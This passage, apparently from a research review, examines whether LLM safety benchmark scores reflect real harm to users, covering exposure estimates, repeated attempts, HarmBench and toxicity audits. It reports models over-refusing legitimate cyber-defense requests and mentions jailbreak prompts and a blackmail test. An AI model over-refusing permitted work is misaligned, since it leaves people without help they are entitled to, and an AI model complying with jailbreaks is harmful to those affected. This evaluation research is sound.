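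The numbers are rough. The judge model in Zeng and colleagues' test scores a refusal as 1, an ambiguous answer as 0.5 and help with the request as 0. Only the 1s count towards the refusal rate, so the calculation treats ambiguous answers as failures. A message that the moderation tool flags as violent may also be quite unlike the test prompts, which are requests for things that regulations or company policies restrict.

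Prevalence varies even more, depending on who the users are and how researchers classify their messages. Zhao and colleagues note that their service required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to say things they would avoid saying elsewhere. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in their dataset (WildChat), 3.08% in a similar one (LMSYS-Chat-1M), and 0.16% in ShareGPT, which contains conversations that users chose to share. A second classifier, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of user messages in WildChat, but only 3.73% were flagged by both tools. The 5.93% figure for sexual content is also uncertain, because another statement in the paper implies about 5.4%.

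Yu and colleagues say they want to show that even coarse prevalences can change how people interpret a benchmark, and that they are not aiming for precise estimates. The data are good enough for that, since a tenfold error would still leave far more exposure to sexual content than to self-harm. But the figure of 11,500 per million is not reliable enough to quote as a fact about chatbots today.

Scores for newer models can't always be used in the formula. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, Naphade (2026) tested 14 models on an updated version of the benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50 on erotic content and 0.90 on violent acts, but these scores are averages that include half points, so a 0.50 could mean that the model fully answered half the prompts or that it gave an evasive answer to every one.

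GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 in every category because filters blocked all the prompts before they reached the models. The formula would give an exposure of zero, but even with no failures on 2,680 prompts, the true failure rate on such prompts could be as high as about 0.1%. If that rate applied to sexual content, which has a prevalence of 5.93%, there would be up to 66 violating answers per million messages.

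### A different mix of requests

Yu and colleagues state that doubling the failure rate within a single category doubles the expected number of harmful exposures. This is true if the number and mix of requests stay the same. But most published scores combine many categories, and the relation can fail entirely for those scores.

Suppose a test gives equal weight to hate and sexual content, and a model fails on 20% of the prompts in each. An update removes all the failures on hate and none of those on sexual content, so the overall failure rate halves to 10%. WildChat has 42 requests for sexual content for every one involving hate, so at those proportions exposure falls by only about 2%. If the update had removed the failures on sexual content instead, the failure rate would still have halved, but exposure would have fallen by about 98%.

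Yu and colleagues suggest choosing test prompts in proportion to real use. This makes the total score easier to interpret, but leaves few prompts for rare requests. A test of 1,000 prompts in the four categories above would have about 858 on sexual content and 7 on self-harm. They also suggest publishing calibrated frequencies next to the raw rates. This avoids the problem, because testers can use as many prompts as they need in each category and apply the weights afterwards.

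The mix can also matter within one category. Zeng and colleagues found that models mostly refused to write hate speech about people's age, but that many often complied when the target was gender or occupation. Within the self-injury category, models generally refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders. If a developer halves the failure rate on self-injury by fixing the model's responses to suicide prompts, the effect on the number of people exposed depends on how many people ask about each topic.

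### Repeated attempts

A user who gets a refusal can ask again, and one violating answer is enough for somebody who needs a set of instructions only once. If each attempt has a 20% chance of getting a violating answer, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one such answer in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 98.8%. Halving the failure rate to 10% lowers this to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 87.8%. The expected number of violating answers halves, from four to two, but the number of people who get at least one falls by only 11%.

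The effect nearly disappears when failures are rare. If the failure rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, the chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts falls from 2.0% to 1.0%.

Real attempts are not fully independent. Suppose a model has a 20% failure rate because it always answers one prompt in five and always refuses the rest. Repeating a refused prompt then never works, and if people don't reword their requests, halving the share of prompts the model answers also halves the share of people who succeed. Most cases probably lie between this one and full independence, and attempts are closer to independent when people try new wordings.

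Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats independence as an approximation and warns that assuming it may make the results look more certain than they are. The study compared a shallow test with a deeper one. The shallow test took three answers to each of about 90 prompts, and the deeper test sampled the same prompts many more times, with more randomness in the model's choice of words. Models with similar scores on the shallow test could have substantially different failure rates on the deeper one. Broadwater also counted gibberish as a failure, so some of these differences may have little to do with harm.

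A short test can also miss failures that are almost certain to occur in a popular product. If one request in 10,000 gets a violating answer, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of finding none, while a million real requests would produce about 100. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from small tests. They estimate how likely each test query is to get a harmful answer, even if it usually gets a refusal, and then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse over 90,000, 86% of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

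Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to succeed. An update that makes the model more reliable on thousands of queries that rarely succeeded, but not on those few, will prevent few failures.

Attempts may also come from a small number of people. Zhao and colleagues looked for popular jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The most common, Narotica, asks for explicit stories. It appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, who each used it 18 or 19 times on average. A classifier flagged the chatbot's reply as toxic in 62% of cases, or about 2,400 replies. Halving that rate would have prevented about 1,200 of them, but a user who tried 18 times would still have had a 99.9% chance of getting at least one. Blocking the prompt altogether would have prevented all 2,400 and affected about one in a thousand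 of the service's users, who had asked for the stories.

### The worst of 25 texts

Some toxicity scores already include repeated attempts. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) had language models continue the beginnings of sentences from the web, 25 times each. One of their measures is the probability that at least one of the 25 continuations gets a toxicity score of 0.5 or more from Perspective API. For non-toxic prompts, this probability was 0.48 for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 0.23 after further training on non-toxic text. Yu and colleagues cite this paper for their example of a toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23, so their two numbers are probably these probabilities rather than average scores.

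A chatbot user normally reads one answer to a request, so the rate per text is a better guide to exposure. If p is the chance that a single text is toxic, and the texts are independent, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵. Solving for p gives:

| Chance of a toxic text in 25 | Fall | Rate per text | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 0.24 (invented) | 50% | 2.6% to 1.1% | 58% |
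| 0.96 to 0.48 (invented) | 50% | 12.1% to 2.6% | 79% |
| 0.48 to 0.23 (GPT-2, non-toxic prompts) | 52% | 2.6% to 1.0% | 60% |
| 0.88 to 0.59 (GPT-2, toxic prompts) | 33% | 8.1% to 3.5% | 57% |

In all four cases, exposure per text falls by a larger proportion than the published measure. In the last case, the extra training probably removed more than half of the toxic texts, but a reader who saw only the drop from 0.88 to 0.59 would think it had removed a third.

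These rates are approximate because some prompts are much more likely than others to produce toxic text. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, found that 4.2% of GPT-2's single outputs exceeded the 0.5 threshold. If the outputs were independent, a set of 25 would have a 66% chance of including at least one above the threshold. That is between Gehman and colleagues' figures of 48% for non-toxic prompts and 88% for toxic ones.

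*Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual language model, points out that the measure also depends on how many texts the tester samples. If 2.6% of texts are toxic, the chance of getting at least one toxic text is 48% in a sample of 25 but only 23% in a sample of ten. A tester could therefore reproduce the whole improvement from 0.48 to 0.23 with an unchanged model by sampling ten texts instead of 25.

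This may have affected one comparison in the original study. A method called PPLM had the lowest probability for non-toxic prompts, 0.17, but it was so slow that Gehman and colleagues sampled only ten texts per prompt. If the 0.17 refers to those ten, the equivalent for 25 texts would be about 0.37, which is worse than the retrained model's 0.23.

### More users and different behaviour

If usage grows, halving the failure rate does not halve the number of violating answers. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. If the failure rate had halved over that period, with the same number and mix of requests per user, the number of violating answers would have fallen by only about 25%. If each user had also sent a third more requests, the number would have stayed about the same.

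Exposure can also fall by a larger percentage than the failure rate, because people who learn that a chatbot usually refuses a certain kind of request may stop asking. If the failure rate halves and the number of such requests falls by 40%, exposure falls by 70%.

Some people whom a chatbot refuses will go to another model. Suppose a chatbot's failures lead to 100 cases of fraud, and 40% of the fraudsters it refuses get the same help elsewhere. If its failures are halved, it contributes to 50 fewer cases, but 20 of those happen anyway with another model's help, so total fraud falls by 30%. The harm that the chatbot itself adds halves, from 60 cases to 30, because 40% of the cases it contributes to would have happened without it.

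### Severity

Halving exposure may not halve harm. Yu and colleagues warn that doubling the failure rate on extremist content could far more than double the harm, because some risks spread non-linearly through society. They don't estimate the size of this effect, but simple examples show that harm could either more than double or less than double.

If an attack requires answers to five questions, and the attacker gets one independent attempt at each, a failure rate of 20% gives a 0.032% chance of getting all five. At 10% the chance is 0.001%, or 32 times smaller. But if one user posts a violating answer on a public forum, thousands of people can read it. Preventing half of such answers does little good if the other half contain the same information.

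Yu and colleagues include severity in an example about copyright, in which they estimate a company's yearly legal costs. Their invented platform has 1,000 daily users who send ten queries each, or about 3.65 million queries a year. They multiply this by four numbers:

- The share of queries that are copyright jailbreaks, about 1%. This is really the share of all common jailbreaks in WildChat, since they had no figure for copyright alone.
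- The failure rate, 0.6%, which is GPT-4 Turbo's result on copyright prompts in HarmBench.
- The chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit, about 0.2%, from 3,944 US copyright cases a year and roughly two million takedown notices.
- The typical award of damages, $31,591.

They round each factor to a power or half-power of ten and get about $10,000 a year. Without rounding, the estimate is about $14,000.

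The typical award is too low for calculating an expected cost because it is the average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the few very large awards. An expected cost requires the ordinary average. Yu and colleagues put an award two standard deviations above the typical one at about $2.9 million. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with that spread, the ordinary average is about $400,000, and the expected cost rises to about $180,000 a year. The choice of average therefore changes the result thirteenfold, while halving the failure rate would only halve it. Yu and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration rather than a forecast, and suggest that companies use their own numbers.

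### Teenagers who ask about mental health

Yu and colleagues also apply this approach to harm to users, in a small test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In the scenarios, a teenager may state the problem openly, hint at it, present it as role-play, or reveal it over several messages. A language model graded the replies on a scale designed for therapists who work with young people. On a sample of 30 replies, its grade exactly matched an expert's 77% of the time.

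The exposure estimate starts with the 5.4 million American teenagers who have used generative AI for mental health advice. It multiplies that figure by an assumed number of conversations a month, the share of teenagers each platform reaches, and the share who have the problem in question, according to a national health survey. The "potential-harm burden" is the result weighted by the severity of the scenarios and by how far the replies fell short of the best grade.

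In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 had the same failure rate, with 12.5% of replies graded below "Good". But the calculation uses a platform share of 59% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude, so the estimates are 46,200 substandard interactions a month for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 for Claude Sonnet 5.

Platform share alone would make the difference about 20-fold, but it is smaller because Claude Sonnet 5's replies fell short by about 1.4 times as much on average, after weighting for severity. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore had a far lower burden even though it did somewhat worse per conversation, so a parent who used the burden to choose a chatbot would be misled. The burden is more useful for deciding where an improvement would help most. By these estimates, halving each model's failure rate would prevent about 23,000 substandard interactions a month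 with GPT-5.6 Sol and about 1,200 with Claude Sonnet 5.

The published results for a third model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, are inconsistent. With a failure rate of 9.7% and a platform share of 10%, it should have about 6,000 substandard interactions a month, but the table lists 14,000, which would require a share of about 23%. Its estimated burden, seven times that of Claude Sonnet 5, is therefore unreliable unless there is another explanation for the difference.

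Yu and colleagues stress that these figures are not platform counts or evidence that anyone was harmed, and that they don't estimate the probability of harm or the number of teenagers affected. The assumptions about exposure are also strong. The share of teenagers who have injured themselves in a suicide attempt may differ greatly from the share of conversations about such attempts, because some of these teenagers may talk to a chatbot about it every night and others may never mention it.

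## Audits of refusal tests

An audit of a refusal test checks the test rather than a model. Auditors compare the test's results with those of other tests, with people's judgement of the same answers, or with how the same models treat legitimate requests. None of these comparisons involves anyone who came to harm. They can still expose a bad proxy for harm, such as a refusal rate that counts gibberish as a refusal. But a test could pass every such audit and still fail to predict what happens to users.

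### Tests that nearly every model passes

*HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, describes the first version of Stanford University's public leaderboard of the same name, which averages results on five datasets into one score. Four of the datasets contain harmful requests: HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests (100 plainly dangerous prompts), AnthropicRedTeam (38,961 attempts to make a model misbehave) and XSTest (450 prompts, some harmful and some harmless). The fifth is a multiple-choice test of social bias.

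Christopher Stewart and colleagues audited the leaderboard in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using results for 81 models from the version online in June 2026. Two judge models had rated each answer on a five-point scale, and the auditors counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks. On SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%. Researchers call these tests saturated because almost every model passed almost every prompt. The average pass rate on HarmBench was 67%.

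A saturated test can still identify an unusually bad model, but it can't rank the others. It also shrinks the gaps between models' overall scores. HELM Safety averages five datasets, so a model that leads another by 20 points on HarmBench and ties with it on the other four is only 4 points ahead overall. Harm can persist even when a test is saturated. Researchers published these three sets of prompts in 2022 and 2023, so developers have had years to train their models on similar requests, and people who want dangerous help have had just as long to find new wordings.

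### Whether HarmBench measures one tendency

A model's HarmBench score is the share of prompts that it passes. It is natural to take this as a measure of one thing, the strength of the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. To test that reading, Stewart and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the pupils are language models and the questions are prompts. Each model has an ability θ. Each prompt has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a pass is then:

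P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of passing a prompt of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of passing one of difficulty 2. A model with more ability is more likely than one with less to pass every prompt for which a is positive. If one model is better at refusing to help with hacking and another is better at refusing to print song lyrics, describing them takes at least two abilities, which statisticians call dimensions.

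Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the HarmBench results, fitted the formula to the rest with different numbers of abilities, and predicted the hidden results. They measured the error with log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the prediction gave to the actual result. The best version with a single ability had a log-loss of 0.322. A version with three abilities, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, had a log-loss of 0.258. This means the typical probability given to the right result rose from about 72% to about 77%. The version with three abilities also predicted better in all five random splits of the data.

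The evidence against a single tendency is firm, but a single ability still predicts a lot. Giving every result a 67% chance of being a pass yields a log-loss of about 0.63. Predictions based on each prompt's difficulty and one ability per model reduce that loss by more than four-fifths as much as predictions that use three abilities.

Copyright requests stand out most. A model's ability on direct requests correlated at 0.79 with its ability on requests inside a scenario, but at only 0.45 with its ability on copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues think this is because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what the model memorised in training. When they removed the copyright prompts, two abilities still predicted slightly better than one (0.278 against 0.293), though they don't take this as proof of two separate tendencies.

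Copyright accounts for 100 of the 398 prompts in the analysis, which is enough to distort a claim about harm to users. If a developer raised its model's pass rate on those prompts from 40% to 80% and changed nothing else, the overall failure rate would fall by ten percentage points, for example from 33% to 23%. Publishers and songwriters might benefit, but the model would give as much help with fraud and weapons as before.

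#### Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic models

If a single tendency explained the results, two models with the same ability would be equally likely to pass a given prompt, whoever made them. Stewart and colleagues checked this by sorting 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands of ability and comparing the two companies' models within each band. They set a threshold by simulating 5,000 sets of results with no difference between the companies.

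Thirteen prompts exceeded the threshold when the models were matched by one overall ability, but only one did when they were matched by ability on the relevant type of prompt. This could happen because two models can each pass 80% of all prompts while one fails mostly on copyright and the other mostly on requests inside a scenario. They would count as equally able overall but have very different chances of passing a copyright prompt.

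Stewart and colleagues don't conclude that the companies' models behave alike. They estimated the ability for each type from the same prompts they were checking, so that estimate could have absorbed a real difference between the companies. When they matched models by subject instead, two cybercrime prompts still exceeded the threshold. They also used a convenience sample, and models from the same company share training methods. The newest models date from November 2025. Judge models gave the verdicts using HELM's scoring rules rather than HarmBench's.

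HarmBench's total score may still be good enough to identify a very permissive model. Models available only through their makers' services passed 78% of the prompts on average, while models with downloadable weights passed 51%. Among models of equal ability, no prompt was harder for one group than for the other. The total score is much weaker evidence that a model with 89% is safer for users than one with 87%.

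### Whether refusal tests agree with one another

If several tests measure the same tendency, they should rank models in much the same order. Desai and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to check this for their 53 models. For n models, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. If one test orders four models A, B, C, D and another orders them B, A, D, C, every place differs by one and ρ is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0, and reversed ones −1.

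Desai and colleagues left out four saturated tests and four with formatting problems, which reduced the number of tests from 56 to 48. The correlations between refusal tests varied widely, and many were close to zero or negative. The average correlation between tests of the same ability, such as reasoning or knowledge, was 0.29 higher than between tests of the same safety concept. The comparison did not cover offensive text, because RealToxicityPrompts was saturated and they stopped collecting results for it early.

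The refusal tests appear to agree more on single prompts than in how they rank models. For each pair of tests, Desai and colleagues predicted hidden results twice, once with a shared ability for both tests and once with a separate ability for each. They compared the predictions by AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a passed prompt above a failed one. Using separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.021 for pairs of refusal tests and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning tests, so the refusal tests had almost as much in common as the reasoning tests did. The refusal tests may rank models differently partly because the differences between models are small.

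The format of a test also matters. One refusal test in the study, a version of SG-Bench, has the model choose between two options. It ranked the models more like other multiple-choice tests did than like refusal tests with written answers. A model that recognises the safer option may still write the dangerous one when a user asks for it.

#### A case of fairly strong agreement

More favourable evidence comes from tests of agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' results on AgentHarm with their answers to 50 forbidden requests under three known jailbreaks. AgentHarm consists of harmful multi-step tasks, and its score depends on how much of each task the agent completes.

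Models that resisted the jailbreaks also tended to do less of the harmful work as agents. The rank correlation across 19 models was +0.72, after adjusting for their results on two knowledge tests. The 95% interval, from resampling the eight developers, runs from 0.17 to 0.97, so the true correlation could be weak or almost perfect.

The two measures that agree both test the same kind of failure, and OpenAI models graded both. The agreement didn't extend to other dangerous behaviour, as the correlation between AgentHarm and a test of whether models avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was only +0.13. The data also exclude two models that couldn't run the AgentHarm tasks. When Wang and colleagues assumed that both models were very safe, the interval widened to include zero.

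The study also shows that small samples can mislead. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell safe records of agents' actions from unsafe ones. Among seven models, the correlation between AgentHarm scores and the share of safe records that a model recognised was −0.64, so the two tests seemed to conflict. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

Even a perfect rank correlation wouldn't tell us whether a halved AgentHarm score goes with a halved failure rate under jailbreaks.

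### Failed answers that count as safe

AgentHarm counts a harmful task as safe whether the agent refuses it or attempts it and fails. In Wang and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe. Its good AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, though that can't be the whole explanation, because other weak models did badly on the test.

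Languages with little text on the web provide a clearer case. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested ten models on 296 harmful requests, written in English and translated into six other languages. Each request included the address of a web page with directly useful material. A model could decline to open the page, or open it and then decide how to answer.

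For four small open models, they found these averages in English and in four languages with little text on the web (Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole):

| Result for the four small models | English | Four other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for which the model opened the page | 61.7% | 92.1% |
| Harmful answers, of those after opening the page | 64.3% | 52.7% |
| Refusals, of the same answers | about 25% | about 25% |
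| Unusable answers, of the same answers | 8.2% | 22.0% |

The models gave a smaller share of harmful answers outside English, and so scored as safer on that measure, because they more often misunderstood the request or wrote something incoherent. They refused no more often than in English. In a separate check, they could state the aim of 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of the requests in the other four languages, depending on the language. Leaving out requests about copyright, 71.0% of their answers were harmful when they understood a request in those languages, compared with 67.9% in English.

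The share of harmful answers also misses part of the problem because it covers only requests for which the model opened the page. The small models opened it much more often outside English. In Swahili and Haitian Creole, harmful answers rose as a share of all requests, even though they fell as a share of requests for which the model opened the page.

Four commercial models from 2025 understood the requests much better, and their share of harmful answers rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in the same four languages. A developer who improved a small model's Igbo without changing its refusals would probably see a similar increase in harmful answers. The exact shares of refusals and unusable answers are uncertain because a language model sorted the answers and nobody checked its sorting by hand.

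#### Answers that comply but don't help

Tests that count every non-refusal as a failure overstate harm when the answers are useless. Suppose a user asks how to launder money and the model replies only that criminals often move money through several businesses. The test counts this reply as a failure, even though it leaves the user no more able to launder money.

Such answers are common enough to change results. Nawal and colleagues examined 200 harmless answers that small models gave after instructions to write in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were refusals. Another 51.5% were excuses about the language or failures to do the task, and a third of these were generic text that a reader couldn't act on. The text alone doesn't show whether the model couldn't do better or was holding back the details.

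#### What people's ratings add

Human raters can judge the content of an answer, but researchers still need to separate refusals from the other rated answers. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, collected 82,256 ratings of answers from eight models. Professional testers wrote the 726 prompts to provoke harmful answers. Raters scored each answer from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5, and they gave refusals a 1, the same score as a harmless and useful answer.

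Claude models had the lowest harm ratings, largely because they refused most often. Newer GPT and Claude models refused less than their predecessors and gave harmful answers more often. This supports a link between refusals and harm as people judge it, at least for hostile prompts. The size of the link is unclear because the paper's numbers conflict. Ford and colleagues report that the rate of successful attacks rose by 8 points for GPT and 10 for Claude, but their rates for individual models imply increases of about 21 and at least 16 points.

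### Bad advice in polite answers

Refusal tests assume a user with bad intentions. But many people who could be harmed by a chatbot's answer are honest users who need good advice about a problem. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 450 questions about privacy, safety and security, adapted from Reddit posts about matters such as hacked accounts, scams and stalking.

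Experts wrote a separate marking scheme for each question. A model earns points for including the right facts and for avoiding statements that could confuse or harm the user, plus some for tone and relevance. One question is about bridges, which hide a person's use of the anonymity network Tor. Its scheme gives 5, 5 and 3 points for including three facts, and 3 and 5 points for avoiding two errors, for a total of 21. A refusal avoids both errors and gets 8 points, or 38%, before any points for tone. An answer with all three facts and the false claim that governments can easily block every bridge gets 18 points, or 86%.

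The average score was 82%, but one answer in ten scored below 65%. GPT 5.0 scored below 65% on 156 of 2,250 answers (7%), and Qwen 3 did so on 800 (36%). Because a mostly good answer can contain one serious error, the number of dangerous answers could be higher or lower than these counts.

Help Net Security's *LLM security advice looks solid until you check the hard cases* describes some of the worst answers. When a user asked how to remove spyware from a phone, most models explained the technical steps but didn't mention that suddenly removing it can alert an abuser and lead to violence. One model suggested that a person hiding from an abuser could wear a disguise to a shop, since abusers rarely go to shops in the middle of the day.

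Neither a refusal rate nor a toxicity score would detect these problems. More refusals wouldn't solve them, because the person would still have spyware on their phone. The models didn't improve steadily with new releases. Within most families, the score changed by −3 to +2 points from one version to the next, although Qwen gained 16.

HelpBench comes closer to measuring harm than a refusal test does, but it still measures text rather than harm itself. Meiklejohn and colleagues used a judge model whose scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.85. The judge was more reliable on facts (0.96) than on tone and relevance (0.78). Each test was also a single question and answer, whereas a real user could mention an abuser in a second message and get better advice.

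### Legitimate requests that models refuse

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied over-refusal with 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests.

| Type of request | Refused |
|---|---|
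| System hardening (closing weak points before an attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The rates were 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. Someone who judged the models only by how often they refused attackers' requests might prefer the strictest one, which was also the least useful to the defenders.

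The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words that attackers also use, such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. The words may not explain the whole difference, because requests that contain them also tend to be about different tasks. Stating that the user had permission seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests with such a statement and 11.6% of those without one. When the researchers removed these statements from refused requests and tried again, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop could have come from trying again, since a model may answer a request that it refused the first time.

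*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) calls the 12.2% outright refusals, but its definition also includes advice to consult a professional and generic guidance without usable detail. The researchers found these answers by matching patterns in the text.

It is harder to say how much harm the refusals did. A student can reword a request or look up the answer, but that takes time during an attack. Campbell and colleagues point out that an automated defence agent may have nobody to reword its requests. They also argue that attackers can switch to models without safeguards while defenders in large organisations can't. However, an attacker could send the same words as a defender, including the claim to have permission, and a model that accepted every such claim would be easy to fool. Campbell and colleagues propose that the system handle permission separately from the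 text of the prompt.

The trade-off appears in other models too. Across the 53 models Desai and colleagues studied, scores on refusal tests and over-refusal tests had an average correlation of −0.42, with higher scores meaning better behaviour on both. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The correlation was weaker among models released from October 2024 onwards (−0.30) than among older ones (−0.51), so developers may be getting better at avoiding the trade-off. But when an update makes a model more cautious with everyone, its refusal rate can improve while users end up worse off, which is a version of the surrogate paradox.

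### Paired tests and safe completions

One remedy is to test harmful and harmless requests together, as XSTest does with prompts that look alike. A harmless prompt might be about how to kill a process on a computer, and a harmful one about how to kill a person. A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will get one of them wrong.

Artificial Analysis's Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, applies the same principle to harmful and harmless requests of the same type, such as requests about hacking, and gives more weight to refusing the harmful ones. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer depends more on judgement.

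The choice of weights can decide which model looks safer. Suppose the index averaged the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with the refusal rate counting double. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones would score 90. A second model that refuses 99% and answers 72% would also score 90. The second model gives a tenth as many violating answers on the test but refuses nearly three times as many harmless requests. Whether that makes it safer depends on how often people send each kind of request and what happens to the people it turns away.

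Some formulas for combining missed unsafe records and false alarms hardly penalise a model for calling everything unsafe. R-Judge reports F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that calls every record unsafe gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 52.7%, so such a model scores 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Publishing the two error rates separately avoids this problem.

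OpenAI changed how it trains its models as well as how it tests them. It introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in 2025. In this training, the grader scores the safety and helpfulness of the answer instead of checking whether the model refused. When someone could ask a question for good or bad purposes, the model can give general information and leave out the details that would let somebody do damage.

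Refusal tests handle partial answers badly. Suppose a user asks which household chemicals react dangerously, and the model explains which ones to keep apart without saying how to produce a gas on purpose. A test that treats every non-refusal as a failure would fail this answer. Campbell and colleagues' method might count it as a refusal because it lacks detail. A judge that looks at the content would probably pass it.

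Grading the content is better but harder. A flat refusal is easy to recognise, while deciding whether a partial answer is safe requires knowing which details a person would need to cause harm. Grading one answer at a time also can't reveal whether the user already has the missing details from another conversation.

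## Audits of toxicity scores against human judgement

A toxicity score predicts how people would judge a text, so auditors can check it by asking people. Most audits cover Perspective API, which supplied most published toxicity scores, but recent ones also cover the tools now replacing it.

### What the raters had to decide

Under Perspective's published definition, a toxic comment is both uncivil and likely to make someone leave the discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the people who labelled Perspective's training comments could call a comment toxic for either reason alone. A rude joke that would make nobody leave could therefore count as toxic in the training data but not under the definition.

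Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, reused Perspective's instructions with small changes. Raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" and "I'm not sure". "Very toxic" meant very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful, or otherwise very likely to make a user leave or give up on sharing their views. Raters were guessing how other people would react, and didn't have to say whether the text upset them.

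The meaning of a score of 0.5 is less clear. Perspective API described the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic, which would make 0.5 an even chance. Conversation AI, the research project behind the models, said the score was based on a text's similarity to comments that people had called toxic. Gehman and colleagues treated it as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated it, although the calibration used an artificial even split of toxic and non-toxic texts. Researchers commonly use 0.5 as the cut-off for calling a text toxic.

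As of early December 2026, Perspective is still running, but it closes on December 31. Jigsaw stopped handling access requests in February and won't help users move to another service. No other tool has replaced Perspective as the standard. Some researchers use Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's public data. Others use guard models, which are language models that classify texts as safe or unsafe. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) measures toxicity with two of these, Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, whose categories include privacy violations and self-harm as well as hate. A toxicity rate from these tools could fall because a model reveals fewer home addresses, so it isn't comparable with a rate from Perspective. Researchers can also ask a general-purpose language model to rate toxicity.

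### Where scores and readers agree

The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are halves of 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale. For 25 texts generated from each prompt, Gehman and colleagues reported both the chance that at least one was toxic and the highest toxicity score, averaged over prompts. When they trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic text, the chance of at least one toxic text roughly halved on non-toxic prompts, but the average highest score for the same texts fell by only 27% (from 0.51 to 0.37). GPT-3, a far larger model, did no better than the original GPT-2 on either the chance of a toxic text (0.50 against 0.48) or the average highest score (0.52 against 0.51).

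Three of the researchers also judged 100 of GPT-2's texts and 100 texts from the web. They agreed with Perspective on 80% of GPT-2's texts and 88% of the web texts. The correlation between their judgements and the scores was 0.65 for GPT-2's texts and 0.83 for the web texts. Perspective was trained on human-written comments, so it isn't surprising that it did somewhat worse on a machine's sentences. Gehman and colleagues also cut off each continuation after 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and Welbl and colleagues note that this can leave half a word that looks like a swear word.

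Welbl and colleagues ran a larger check on a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, which they made less toxic in three ways. They removed documents with high Perspective scores from its training data. They filtered its output by generating up to four texts and using a second classifier to pick one. They also used PPLM, a method that steers the model away from toxicity as it generates text. At least three people rated each of 300 texts from every version.

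When one version of this model had a clearly lower average Perspective score than another, its average toxicity rating from people was generally lower too. This is the best evidence in favour of toxicity scores.

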